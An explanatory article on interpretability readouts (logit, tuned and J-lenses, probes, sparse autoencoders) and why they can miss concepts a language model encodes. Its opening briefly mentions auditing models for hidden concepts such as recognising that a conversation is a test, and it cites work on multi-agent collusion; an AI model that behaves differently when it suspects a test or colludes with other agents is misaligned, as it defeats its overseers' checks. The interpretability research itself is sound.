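# Token-level concept detection in language models, and the concepts it misses

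## What token-level readouts report, and what "present" means

Token-level concept detection means using tokens to judge which concepts a language model represents. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. Between reading and writing, the model computes with long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly, so researchers translate them into a ranked list of words or a score for each token of a passage. They use these readouts to trace how a model reaches an answer. They also use them for auditing, which means looking for concepts that the output does not reveal, such as a sign that the model has classed a conversation as a test. The readouts sometimes miss a concept that the model does represent, which can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that it is absent.

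Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give a small case. They fed Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, an unfinished sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The right ending is "event horizon", and on the way there the model should identify the object, a black hole. At layer 24 a word-list readout called the J-lens puts "black" in eighth place. "Black hole" is not on the list and could not be, because the list has one entry per token and "black hole" takes two. The entry "black" would fit black coffee just as well. When Gong and colleagues scored whole phrases against the same internal vector, "black hole" came first, so the vector does seem to have carried the full concept. (They also warn that a sentence which implies an intermediate step does not guarantee that the model takes it.)

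This failure is relatively mild, because the list contains a fragment that a reader who knows the prompt could complete. Other concepts may leave no recognisable fragment.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

GPT-2, an older and much-studied model, is a convenient size for an explanation. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In its largest version the model represents each token of its input as a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers. Each layer adds something to it:

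$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the model's vector at layer $\ell$ for one token position. Many papers call it the residual stream. $F_\ell$ is the computation in layer $\ell$, where attention brings in information from other positions and a feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. A model with 48 layers produces 480 hidden states for ten tokens of text, and a readout normally uses one of them at a time.

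The feed-forward block consists of units, also called neurons. A unit's input weights determine how strongly a hidden state activates it. Its output weights form a vector, which the unit adds to the hidden state in proportion to its activation.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state, a vector of 1,600 numbers, by a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Apart from a rescaling step just before the multiplication, a token's score is the inner product of its row with the hidden state, so it is large when the two point the same way. Each token therefore corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space. These 50,257 directions cannot all be linearly independent, because the space has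 only 1,600 dimensions.

### Three kinds of readout

A token-level readout shows which tokens an internal vector points to. It takes the vector's inner product with every token's direction, sorts the tokens by score and lists the highest. This works on any vector with the same number of dimensions as the token directions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes its use on hidden states, the outputs of attention heads and the output weights of single neurons, where one neuron may promote a cluster such as "press", "news" and "media". Researchers also apply it to directions they have computed themselves. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring tokens for such a direction.

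Another approach is to run a lot of text through the model and record the tokens on which a unit is active. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found units for a writing style this way, by comparing average activations on texts in two styles. If no text in the sample involves the concept, the relevant units stay inactive and the search misses them. The list of words that activate a unit may also differ from the list of words it promotes, because the first comes from the unit's input side and the second from its output side.

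Both of these are lexical readouts, which report the content of a state or unit as a list of tokens. A detector instead starts from a concept $c$ that the researcher has chosen and gives every token $z$ of a text a score $s_c(z)$. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) flags the tokens with $s_c(z) \ge \tau_c$, where $\tau_c$ is a threshold specific to the concept, and uses the flags both to decide whether a sample contains the concept and to locate it. The score can come from an average of examples, a linear separator or a cluster. A detector needs only examples of the concept, not a name for it in the vocabulary, but it still scores one position at a time.

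### The logit lens

The unembedding matrix fits the last layer. The simplest lexical readout applies it to earlier ones anyway:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. The formula follows from the layer equation above. The final hidden state equals $h_\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. Its ranking shows the next-token prediction that the model would make if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

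The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the idea in *interpreting GPT* (2020), which applied it to GPT-2 and found that the middle layers produced sensible guesses, which the later layers refined. Nostalgebraist expected the activations to hold other information "that cannot be understood by looking at logits over tokens", and called the method a lens for that reason. In one of the post's examples, the text includes "when people say plasma" and later ends with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word, but the word reaches the top of the list only in the last layers. The model must have kept some representation of the word in order to copy it, but the list at that position gave little sign of it through most of the layers.

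The post also explains how the logit lens could fail completely. A model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. All the information would survive, but the logit lens would output nonsense. GPT-2 does not do this because its architecture and training happen to favour small additions in a stable coordinate system.

The logit lens works less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top entry in more than half of the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some words. Averaged over many texts, its distribution differed from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter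 model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits. Part of the problem is that the coordinates change from layer to layer, so a matrix made for the last layer decodes earlier ones inaccurately.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

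They froze the model and trained only the correction, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final output distribution. Because the target is not the true next word, training does not reward the lens for learning facts about the text that the model has missed. The ranking is the best guess at the model's final prediction that this simple family of corrections can make from the state at layer $\ell$. Bias and prediction error were both well below those of the logit lens.

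That target is awkward for finding concepts, though, because it doesn't reward the lens for showing a concept that the model computes partway through and never outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer. When a prompt requires the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens shows "red" from early on, while "Mars" appears lower down, if at all.

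### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to catch such intermediate concepts. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final hidden state at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

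$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

and then applies the unembedding matrix as before:

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The three lenses differ only in what they do to $h_\ell$ before the unembedding. The logit lens leaves it unchanged, which is equivalent to setting $J_\ell = I$, the identity matrix. The tuned lens applies a map fitted to predict the model's output, and the J-lens applies a map computed from the model's derivatives.

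The top tokens in a J-lens list are those that the state would, on average across many contexts, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix this general tendency with that prompt's particular use of the concept. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives the same interpretation mathematically, showing that the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear predictor of upcoming outputs, with errors where the network is nonlinear or its activations are far from Gaussian. A high rank therefore describes typical contexts and is not direct evidence that the model will produce the word in this one or is currently relying on its meaning.

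The ranking also has a simple geometric form, which Gong and colleagues write out. Softmax does not change the order of the scores, and the rescaling divides them all by the same number. So the rank of a token $w$ depends only on the inner product

$$\langle d_\ell(w),\, h_\ell\rangle, \qquad d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top \Gamma^\top u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix and $\Gamma$ holds fixed weights from the rescaling step. Each token has one direction per layer, and the lens measures how far the state extends along it. These directions overlap, as *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) points out, so several tokens can score high for one state without each standing for a separate concept.

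How well the J-lens works seems to depend on the model and the layer, so it needs testing on each new model. Gurnee and colleagues describe the readouts in roughly the first third of the network as noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changed how the derivatives propagate backwards and recovered some concepts in those layers that the J-lens had missed entirely, so at least some of the misses were due to the method. An outside assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and found the lens useful but limited. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found it worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues worked on large production models and left open whether small ones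 have the same structure, so the GPT-2 result may show where the lens stops working more than it contradicts their findings.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

Three other tools can find a concept without needing a word for it, or test what the model does with it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It computes a list of activations, $a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and rebuilds the state as $\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

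$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a\rVert_1$$

so that the copy is accurate (the first term) and most activations are zero (the second). According to Zhang and colleagues the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the hidden state has dimensions. Each entry is a feature, with a fixed direction and an activation at every token. The tool finds features without labels, and someone still has to work out what each one means. In practice people do this with the same two token lists that they use for neurons: the words a feature's direction promotes and the words on which it is active. A feature can therefore capture a concept properly and still end up with a misleading label.

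A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property they have labelled in advance, such as whether a sentence is true. Probes are usually linear, $\hat y = \text{softmax}(W_P h)$, and take as input either the state at one chosen position or an average over all positions in the text. A probe can detect only the properties it was trained to predict. Its success shows that the information is recoverable from the hidden states, but not that the model relies on it, so careful probing studies add controls.

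Researchers steer a model by changing its hidden state and observing the effect on its output. Steering with a direction $v$ replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes the component along $v$, and a swap exchanges the components along two directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" and "ant" directions, the top answer changed from 8 to 6.

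### Three senses of "present"

The spider example is about as strong as evidence gets, because the concept appeared in the list and changing the concept changed the answer. Often only one of these is true, and then it matters which one a researcher means by calling a concept present.

A concept is decodable if some classifier can recover it from the hidden states. Part of speech is the standard example, and researchers have long trained classifiers to extract it. A concept is nameable if a token list shows it, and used if changing it changes the model's behaviour.

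Whether a concept counts as nameable depends on the length of the list. At layer 24 of the black-hole prompt, "black" is among the top ten tokens but not the top five. It also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective ("unacceptable"), but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens anywhere in the passage. When they asked instead for the next word's part of speech, the model again respected the grammar, and adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same text.

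In the same team's experiment on line length, a concept shaped the model's behaviour without appearing in the lens's list of tokens. The model continued text wrapped at a fixed width and broke its lines at about the right column. No number tokens appeared in the J-lens during this task, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the line length, it answered 46, and number tokens appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same swap changed that answer to 65. The model must have used some record of the length to place the line breaks, but that record did not lie along the directions that the lens reads.

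A readout can also list a concept that the model isn't using for its current task. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model reported, and changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. It therefore wasn't using the listed concept, in that form, to write the next sentence. These experiments were small, with eleven passages for line length and eight for language, but the effects were close to all-or-nothing.

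Any claim that a model "uses" a concept must therefore specify the task and the direction. A failed swap shows that the model does not use one direction in one task. The model may also hold the same information somewhere else, as it plainly did with Spanish. A missed concept is one that a lexical readout reports as absent although another test (a probe, an intervention or the model's behaviour) shows that the model encodes it.

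### Three senses of "distributed"

The usual explanation for a missed concept is that its encoding is distributed. "Distributed" also has three meanings, and they call for different remedies.

A concept's encoding can be spread over the directions of several tokens, so that no single token's direction carries it. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, appears in the J-lens as separate entries for "prompt" and "injection", which the user of the lens has to combine. They suspect that some abstract concepts are spread far more diffusely across tokens, even when the model represents the concept as one clean direction. A sparse autoencoder might then capture the concept in a single feature while the J-lens's word list shows nothing recognisable.

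A network can also spread an encoding across units. Networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving features nearly perpendicular directions that cut across many neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Each concept then slightly shifts many neurons, which also respond to other, unrelated concepts. Suppose that a concept raises each of 400 units by a tenth of a standard deviation, with independent noise. Nobody would notice the change in any single unit, but the sum of all 400 rises by 40 against a noise of 20, or two standard deviations, which a linear probe could pick up easily. This spread is unrelated to whether the concept has a name. The direction for "spider" may itself run across many units, and a word list still finds it easily.

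Finally, an encoding can be spread across many tokens. If a letter is slightly formal in every sentence but markedly formal in none, a detector that flags individual tokens above a high threshold may flag nothing, even though the letter's average score clearly separates it from a casual one. The highest single score works better when a text states a concept outright in one phrase, because averaging dilutes a strong local signal. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* argues that this concentrated pattern is the normal one in transformers, with the reliable evidence for a concept found in a small number of very high-scoring tokens.

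## Theory: how an encoded concept can be missing from the token list

An invented example with simple numbers shows how a hidden state can strongly encode a concept even when none of the tokens in its top-ten list are related to it.

### A concept spread over many token directions

Let the hidden state be

$$h = 3v + 10u + \varepsilon$$

where $v$ and $u$ are perpendicular directions of length one. The concept that a researcher is looking for lies along $v$, and the topic of the surrounding text lies along $u$. The last term, $\varepsilon$, stands for everything else in the state. It varies from text to text, and here it is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. Token directions also have length one, so a token's score is simply how far the state extends along its direction.

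Ten tokens fit the topic. Each has a cosine of 0.6 with $u$ and so scores about 6. Another 200 tokens are loosely related to the concept, and each has a cosine of 0.1 with $v$ and scores about 0.3. Apart from their shared component along $v$, the directions of these 200 tokens are perpendicular to one another.

None of the 200 related tokens gets near the top ten. Noise typically moves a score by about 0.5, so it would have to raise a related token's score by roughly ten standard deviations for that token to overtake even the weakest topic word. A moderately longer list would not help either. If the vocabulary also contains 50,000 tokens unrelated to $v$ or $u$, their scores vary around zero and about 27% of them exceed 0.3 by chance, which puts a typical related token around 13,700th place. If the concept had its own word, with a direction of exactly $v$, that word would score 3 and come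 eleventh, just behind the topic words, and a top-twenty list would show it.

The spread-out concept is still easy to detect for someone who knows its direction, $v$. The table compares states that contain $3v$ with states that don't. Separation is the difference between the two average scores, in standard deviations of the noise. The error rate assumes a threshold halfway between the two averages.

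| Measurement | Separation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score of one related token | 0.6 | 38% |
| Average score of all 200 related tokens | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| Probe along $v$ | 6 | 0.1% |

The middle figure comes from

$$\frac{0.3}{0.5\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.99/200}} \approx 4.9$$

The term $0.99/200$ is the noise that differs from token to token, which averaging reduces. The term $0.1^2$ is noise along $v$, which all 200 tokens share, so averaging can't remove it. As the number of related tokens grows, the separation would approach the probe's 6 without passing it.

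### What the full list still contains

The average in the table uses nothing but token scores, so the information must be somewhere in the complete list. In fact the complete list usually contains almost everything in the state. Vocabularies are much larger than hidden states: Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, gives 201,088 tokens against 2,880 dimensions for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. That makes about 70 scores for every unknown number. If $h$ is the state after the final rescaling and $s = W_U h$ is the full list of scores, then ordinary linear algebra recovers the state:

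$$h = (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} W_U^\top s$$

The formula requires the columns of $W_U$ to be linearly independent. Softmax probabilities determine the scores only up to a constant added to every score, but this constant cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved and applied a version of this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. They showed that, for a model with $D$ dimensions, the log-probabilities of $D$ tokens, each measured relative to that of one additional reference token, are a linear transformation of the final hidden state. If that transformation has full rank, these log-probabilities retain all the information in the hidden state. Some of the first $D$ tokens in the vocabulary had nearly dependent directions, so in practice they used a random set of $D + 100$ tokens. They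 estimated that about 4,600 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 100,277 log-probabilities would be enough.

The rescaling step discards a state's original length. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes how the common form of normalisation keeps the state's direction and sets its length to a fixed value, so all normalised states lie on a sphere. The paper gives an explicit inverse that takes a full list of log-probabilities back to a point on that sphere. GPT-2 uses an older form of normalisation that also subtracts the average of the state's coordinates, which removes one more dimension.

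The same reasoning applies to all three lenses at earlier layers, provided the extra matrix in the tuned lens or J-lens is invertible. A linear probe on the normalised state therefore has an exact equivalent that uses the full list of scores.

A top-ten list can miss an encoded concept because it discards all lower scores. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) show in *Reading Between the Dots* how much the cutoff can matter. They studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models that solve certain short problems more often when a run of meaningless dots follows the question. The intermediate results, such as Mozart's age at death in an addition problem, never appear in the text. The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and dot, subtracted the average over examples, and pooled the scores over positions. The hidden value was among the top two tokens in 35 to 85% of cases, depending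 on the model and task. When another language model chose from the top 50 tokens, it recovered the value in 82 to 94% of cases. Some of that gain is due to this second model's interpretation, but controls indicated that it was choosing from values in the list rather than guessing from the kind of problem.

Those hidden values were numbers, cities and chemical elements, all of which have names. No entry names a concept like $v$, so reading fifty entries instead of ten would not help. Even with the complete list, a reader would still have to know in advance which 200 entries to average. The scores do not suggest a unique answer either. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that many different combinations of tokens add up to the same state. A list of scores also has no word order, which matters for concepts whose names are phrases. Someone who has examples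 of texts with and without the concept can learn the right weights from them, but that amounts to training a probe.

### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

Some researchers give a different explanation, that models keep part of their content in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. Five converged, and Oskin concluded from them that a network holds its intermediate content in directions that the unembedding "throws away".

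This can't be literally true if the matrix has full rank, because a direction is invisible only if it is perpendicular to every token's row, and these models have 50,257 rows in a space of 768 dimensions. Oskin passed what each block adds to the hidden state through the final rescaling and the unembedding, then measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores. For attention, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. An angle near 90 degrees means that the block's scores have little to do with the final prediction. The scores may still be large, so the angle doesn't show that the block's output is invisible to the unembedding. For example, a block that contributed "Mars" on the way to the answer "red" could produce such an angle with "Mars" at the top of its token list.

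The experiments may explain why the lists at early layers rarely resemble the answer. Attention averages vectors from different positions. If those vectors already looked like next-word predictions, averaging would mix one position's prediction into another's. Oskin rotated the vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions, which raised the model's prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. Without the averaging across positions, the ratio was only 1.05. So keeping intermediate content away from the directions of the words about to be predicted seems to help these small models predict accurately.

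A weaker form of the invisibility claim, that a concept can be nearly invisible, has better support. The singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix splits the state space into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value, the factor by which the unembedding stretches it. A concept along a direction with a tiny singular value changes the scores so little that no token moves noticeably in the list.

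GPT-2 Small has such directions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop almost to zero around the 755th of 768. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that infers a model's hidden dimension from its outputs, which gave 757 for GPT-2 Small instead of 768. Higher numerical precision showed that all 768 dimensions were in use, although the last dozen or so were much weaker than the rest. The content of these directions can therefore be recovered, but only from very precise scores.

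Stolfo and colleagues also found that a few neurons in the last layer have unusually large output weights and write almost entirely into the weakest directions, where they should have little direct effect on the token scores. These neurons act through the rescaling step. They make the state longer, so the rescaling divides everything by a larger number and all the token scores shrink together. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of tokens hardly changes. A list of top words can't reveal this effect because it shows only the ranking.

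Other models also have these weak directions, although the drop is less abrupt than in GPT-2. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, examined the LLaMA 2 models, whose singular values decline only at the very end, and called the 5% of directions with the smallest values "dark". The experiments suggested that these directions hold a large vector that marks the first token as the place to send excess attention. This excess arises because an attention head must always distribute a fixed total of attention, even when no token is relevant. Cancedda had expected models to use the dark directions to store long-range information about the text, where it would not interfere with the next prediction.

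Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, returned to Cancedda's original idea, disturbing the dark directions at every position except the first token. In one test, they gave the models a passage with a false fact that contradicted what the models had learned in training, then asked about that fact. Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. Shuffling the dark components among the positions after the first token in four of its layers cut this to 22%. Shuffling a control set of middling directions, chosen to do the same damage to ordinary text prediction, cut it only to 81%. The dark shuffle barely changed recall of well-known facts when there was no passage to read. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern more weakly, with its preference for the passage's answer falling from 83% to 65%.

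So directions that the unembedding barely reads can hold content that a model uses, at least in Qwen3-8B, though Kuleshova and colleagues did not identify any particular concept there. Their finding is a bigger problem for the logit lens than for the J-lens. The disturbance changed the answers, so later layers must convert some of this content into directions that the unembedding does read, and a lens that accounts for those layers could in principle detect it.

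### A concept spread over units

When superposition spreads a concept thinly over hundreds of units, a weighted sum of the units recovers it. But weighted sums fail for some combinations, and the standard example is the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true.

Suppose two units are each on in half of all texts, independently of each other, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is on. Among texts with the concept, the first unit is on half the time. Among texts without it, the units are either both on or both off, so the first unit is again on half the time. The same is true of the second unit. A researcher who examines only one unit can therefore do no better than guess whether the concept is present, even though the two units together determine it.

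Adding the units together does not solve the problem. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off, any weighted sum $ax_1 + bx_2$ has an average of $(a+b)/2$ whether or not the concept is present. The best possible threshold on such a sum is right for three of the four combinations. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, would do worse: on balanced data it would give both units a weight of zero. The exact formula for the concept needs a product:

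$$c = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

Token scores are also weighted sums, so every token in the vocabulary has the same average score with the concept as without it. The full list still contains the pattern, as the full-rank argument requires, but only an analysis of how the scores vary together would reveal it.

This failure may apply to one layer but not to the whole model. A later feed-forward block can compute the exclusive-or and write the result along a single direction, where a linear probe can easily find it. Until then, the concept is decodable, but not linearly. The exclusive-or proves only that checking units one at a time can never rule a concept out, and experiments are needed to determine how often real concepts behave this way.

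*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a way to look for such cases. It compares the accuracy of the plain logit lens with that of a logit lens preceded by a small trained nonlinear network:

$$\Delta(\ell) = A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell) - A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$$

The paper interprets a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding and predicts that steering is unlikely to work at that layer, even though the information is present. But the gap could also occur if the layer stores the concept linearly in rotated coordinates, because the plain logit lens would fail and the nonlinear network would succeed. Comparing the network with a trained linear correction, such as the tuned lens, would distinguish between the two explanations.

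### A concept spread over positions

For evidence spread over a text, the outcome depends on how a detector combines its scores. A convenient measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the averages are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, then

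$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\delta/\sqrt{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A concept such as formal tone might raise the score of every token in a 100-token text by 0.2 standard deviations. A single token's score then gives an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging all 100 scores divides the noise's standard deviation by ten, so the shift becomes two standard deviations of the average and the AUC rises to 0.92. Taking the highest score instead loses nearly all of this evidence and gives an AUC below 0.65.

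Now suppose the concept appears in a single word, which raises one token's score by 4 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average rises by only 0.04 against noise of 0.1, which gives an AUC of 0.61. Using the highest score instead gives an AUC of about 0.94, because the largest of 100 pure-noise scores is usually around 2.5.

The figure of 0.92 depends heavily on the scores being independent, but neighbouring tokens in a real text share a subject, a style and much of their context. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.05, averaging 100 tokens would give an AUC of 0.72, and averaging more tokens could not raise it above 0.74. Averaging over real text could therefore help much less than it would if the scores were independent.

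### The argument that everything is decodable

All of these derivations treat the concept as encoded because some classifier can recover it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) casts doubt on how much that means. It proves that, under common assumptions, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output.

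Their proof considers two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and the squared distance between their final states as the model's parameters $\theta$ vary:

$$f(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so $f$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters for which the two states differ, so $f$ is not zero everywhere, and random initialisation has zero probability of landing in the set where it is zero. They also show that gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 can't move a region of positive volume into that set in any finite number of steps. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all of them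 at once.

Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. In each of several models, they compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, while their threshold for a collision was one millionth. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position until the model reproduces the observed state. It recovered every token in a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each.

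The consequence for concept detection is far-reaching. Let $c(s)$ be any property of a text whatsoever, such as whether it is sarcastic or whether its number of vowels is prime. Because the state $r(s)$ identifies the text, there is a function that recovers the property from the state:

$$g(r(s)) = c(s), \qquad g = c \circ r^{-1}$$

So every property of the text can be decoded by some classifier. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. The theorem also holds at initialisation, so the same is true of an untrained network with random weights, which has learned no concepts. If a concept counts as encoded whenever some classifier can decode it, a word list "misses" every property it doesn't name, and the definition of a missed concept is nearly trivial. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an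 extension of the proof, with the same assumptions, from hidden states to the model's full set of next-token probabilities, so every property would be decodable from those too.

The argument is correct, so the fact that some classifier can decode a concept isn't evidence that the model represents it. But the argument implies very little about how hard the decoding is. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly notes that, in reconstructing prompts, injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. The function $g$ might be a lookup table with an entry for every possible prompt. It might also reconstruct the text and pass it to a second language model that recognises sarcasm, in which case the second model would be the one representing the concept.

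Injectivity also guarantees only that states differ, and the difference may be too small to survive noise or rounding. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured the distances between states in LLaMA 3 and Qwen models. No states collided at full precision or when the activations were rounded to 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights, not its activations. For the pairs of prompts that were hardest to separate, the distance relative to the number of differing tokens also shrank as contexts grew longer.

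A probe result is informative when the classifier is limited. A single direction learned from a modest number of examples cannot memorize a table of prompts, so if it still works on new texts and under noise, the concept must be easy to read from the model's states. The same probe should also do clearly worse on an untrained network; otherwise, its success does not depend on what the model has learned. The probe along $v$ could meet this standard, as could a classifier with one product term for the exclusive-or, but a linear probe for the exclusive-or could not.

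## Experiments on single units and sparse features

Superposition makes single units hard to interpret, so it is hard to measure how often real concepts are spread over many units. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) tried to avoid this problem by training a model whose units are easier to interpret.

### Detection and naming

Oskin's model has 12 layers and 125 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. In each feed-forward block, two banks of detectors read the hidden state $h$:

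$$A = \sigma(W_a h), \qquad B = \sigma(W_b h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which keeps every detector's value between 0 and 1. The block's units combine the detectors in pairs. Half of the units compute $A_iB_i$, which is high only when both detectors are on ("A and B"). The others compute $A_i(1-B_i)$, or "A and not B". The exclusive-or needed a product of this kind. The design makes it clearer what a unit detects, but it does not control what the unit writes, because training can set the output weights to any values.

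A detector that hovers around 0.5 would still be hard to interpret. Oskin therefore penalised the average of $v(1-v)$, where $v$ is a detector's value. This quantity is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. On its own the penalty ruined the model: only 2% of the feed-forward detectors still gave clear answers that depended on the input, and most gave the same value for every input. An identity explains why:

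$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{Var}(v)$$

where $\mu$ is the detector's average value. The penalty is zero for a detector that switches cleanly between 0 and 1, but it is also zero for one that is stuck at 0. Oskin fixed this with a second penalty on detectors whose variance fell below 0.003. The final version, which also let each unit keep part of a conventional nonlinearity, predicted text about as well as a conventional model of the same size.

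Oskin calls a detector selective if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. In the final model, 78% of the feed-forward detectors qualified. This standard is fairly low. A detector that is fully on for one token in 300 and off for the rest would pass, even if the tokens that turn it on have nothing in common. The share that qualifies can also change by tens of percentage points from one saved version of the model to another, because many detectors are just above the variance threshold.

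Oskin tested whether each unit could be named by applying the logit lens to its output weights and checking if the top tokens formed a recognisable category. They did for 7,131 of 18,432 units (38.7%). The share rose to 65.3% when units could pass with either the logit lens or a tuned lens, and in one layer it rose from 15% to 73%. Many units that had seemed unnameable were therefore writing in coordinates that the logit lens doesn't fit. In the last layer, only about 10% of units were nameable, and rotated coordinates can't be the reason, because the tuned lens there barely differs from the logit lens. Oskin attributes this to the units making fine adjustments to the scores of many tokens.

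Neither lens could name about 35% of the units. That figure probably overstates how many units detect something that has no name, because 22% of the detectors were not selective. Oskin reports that the nameable units were all selective. If that also holds for those that only the tuned lens could name, and if the percentages describe the same units, then the selective but nameless units make up 78 − 65.3, or about 13% of the total, which is roughly one selective unit in six. Oskin compares the nameless units to function vectors, directions that can steer a model without decoding to words.

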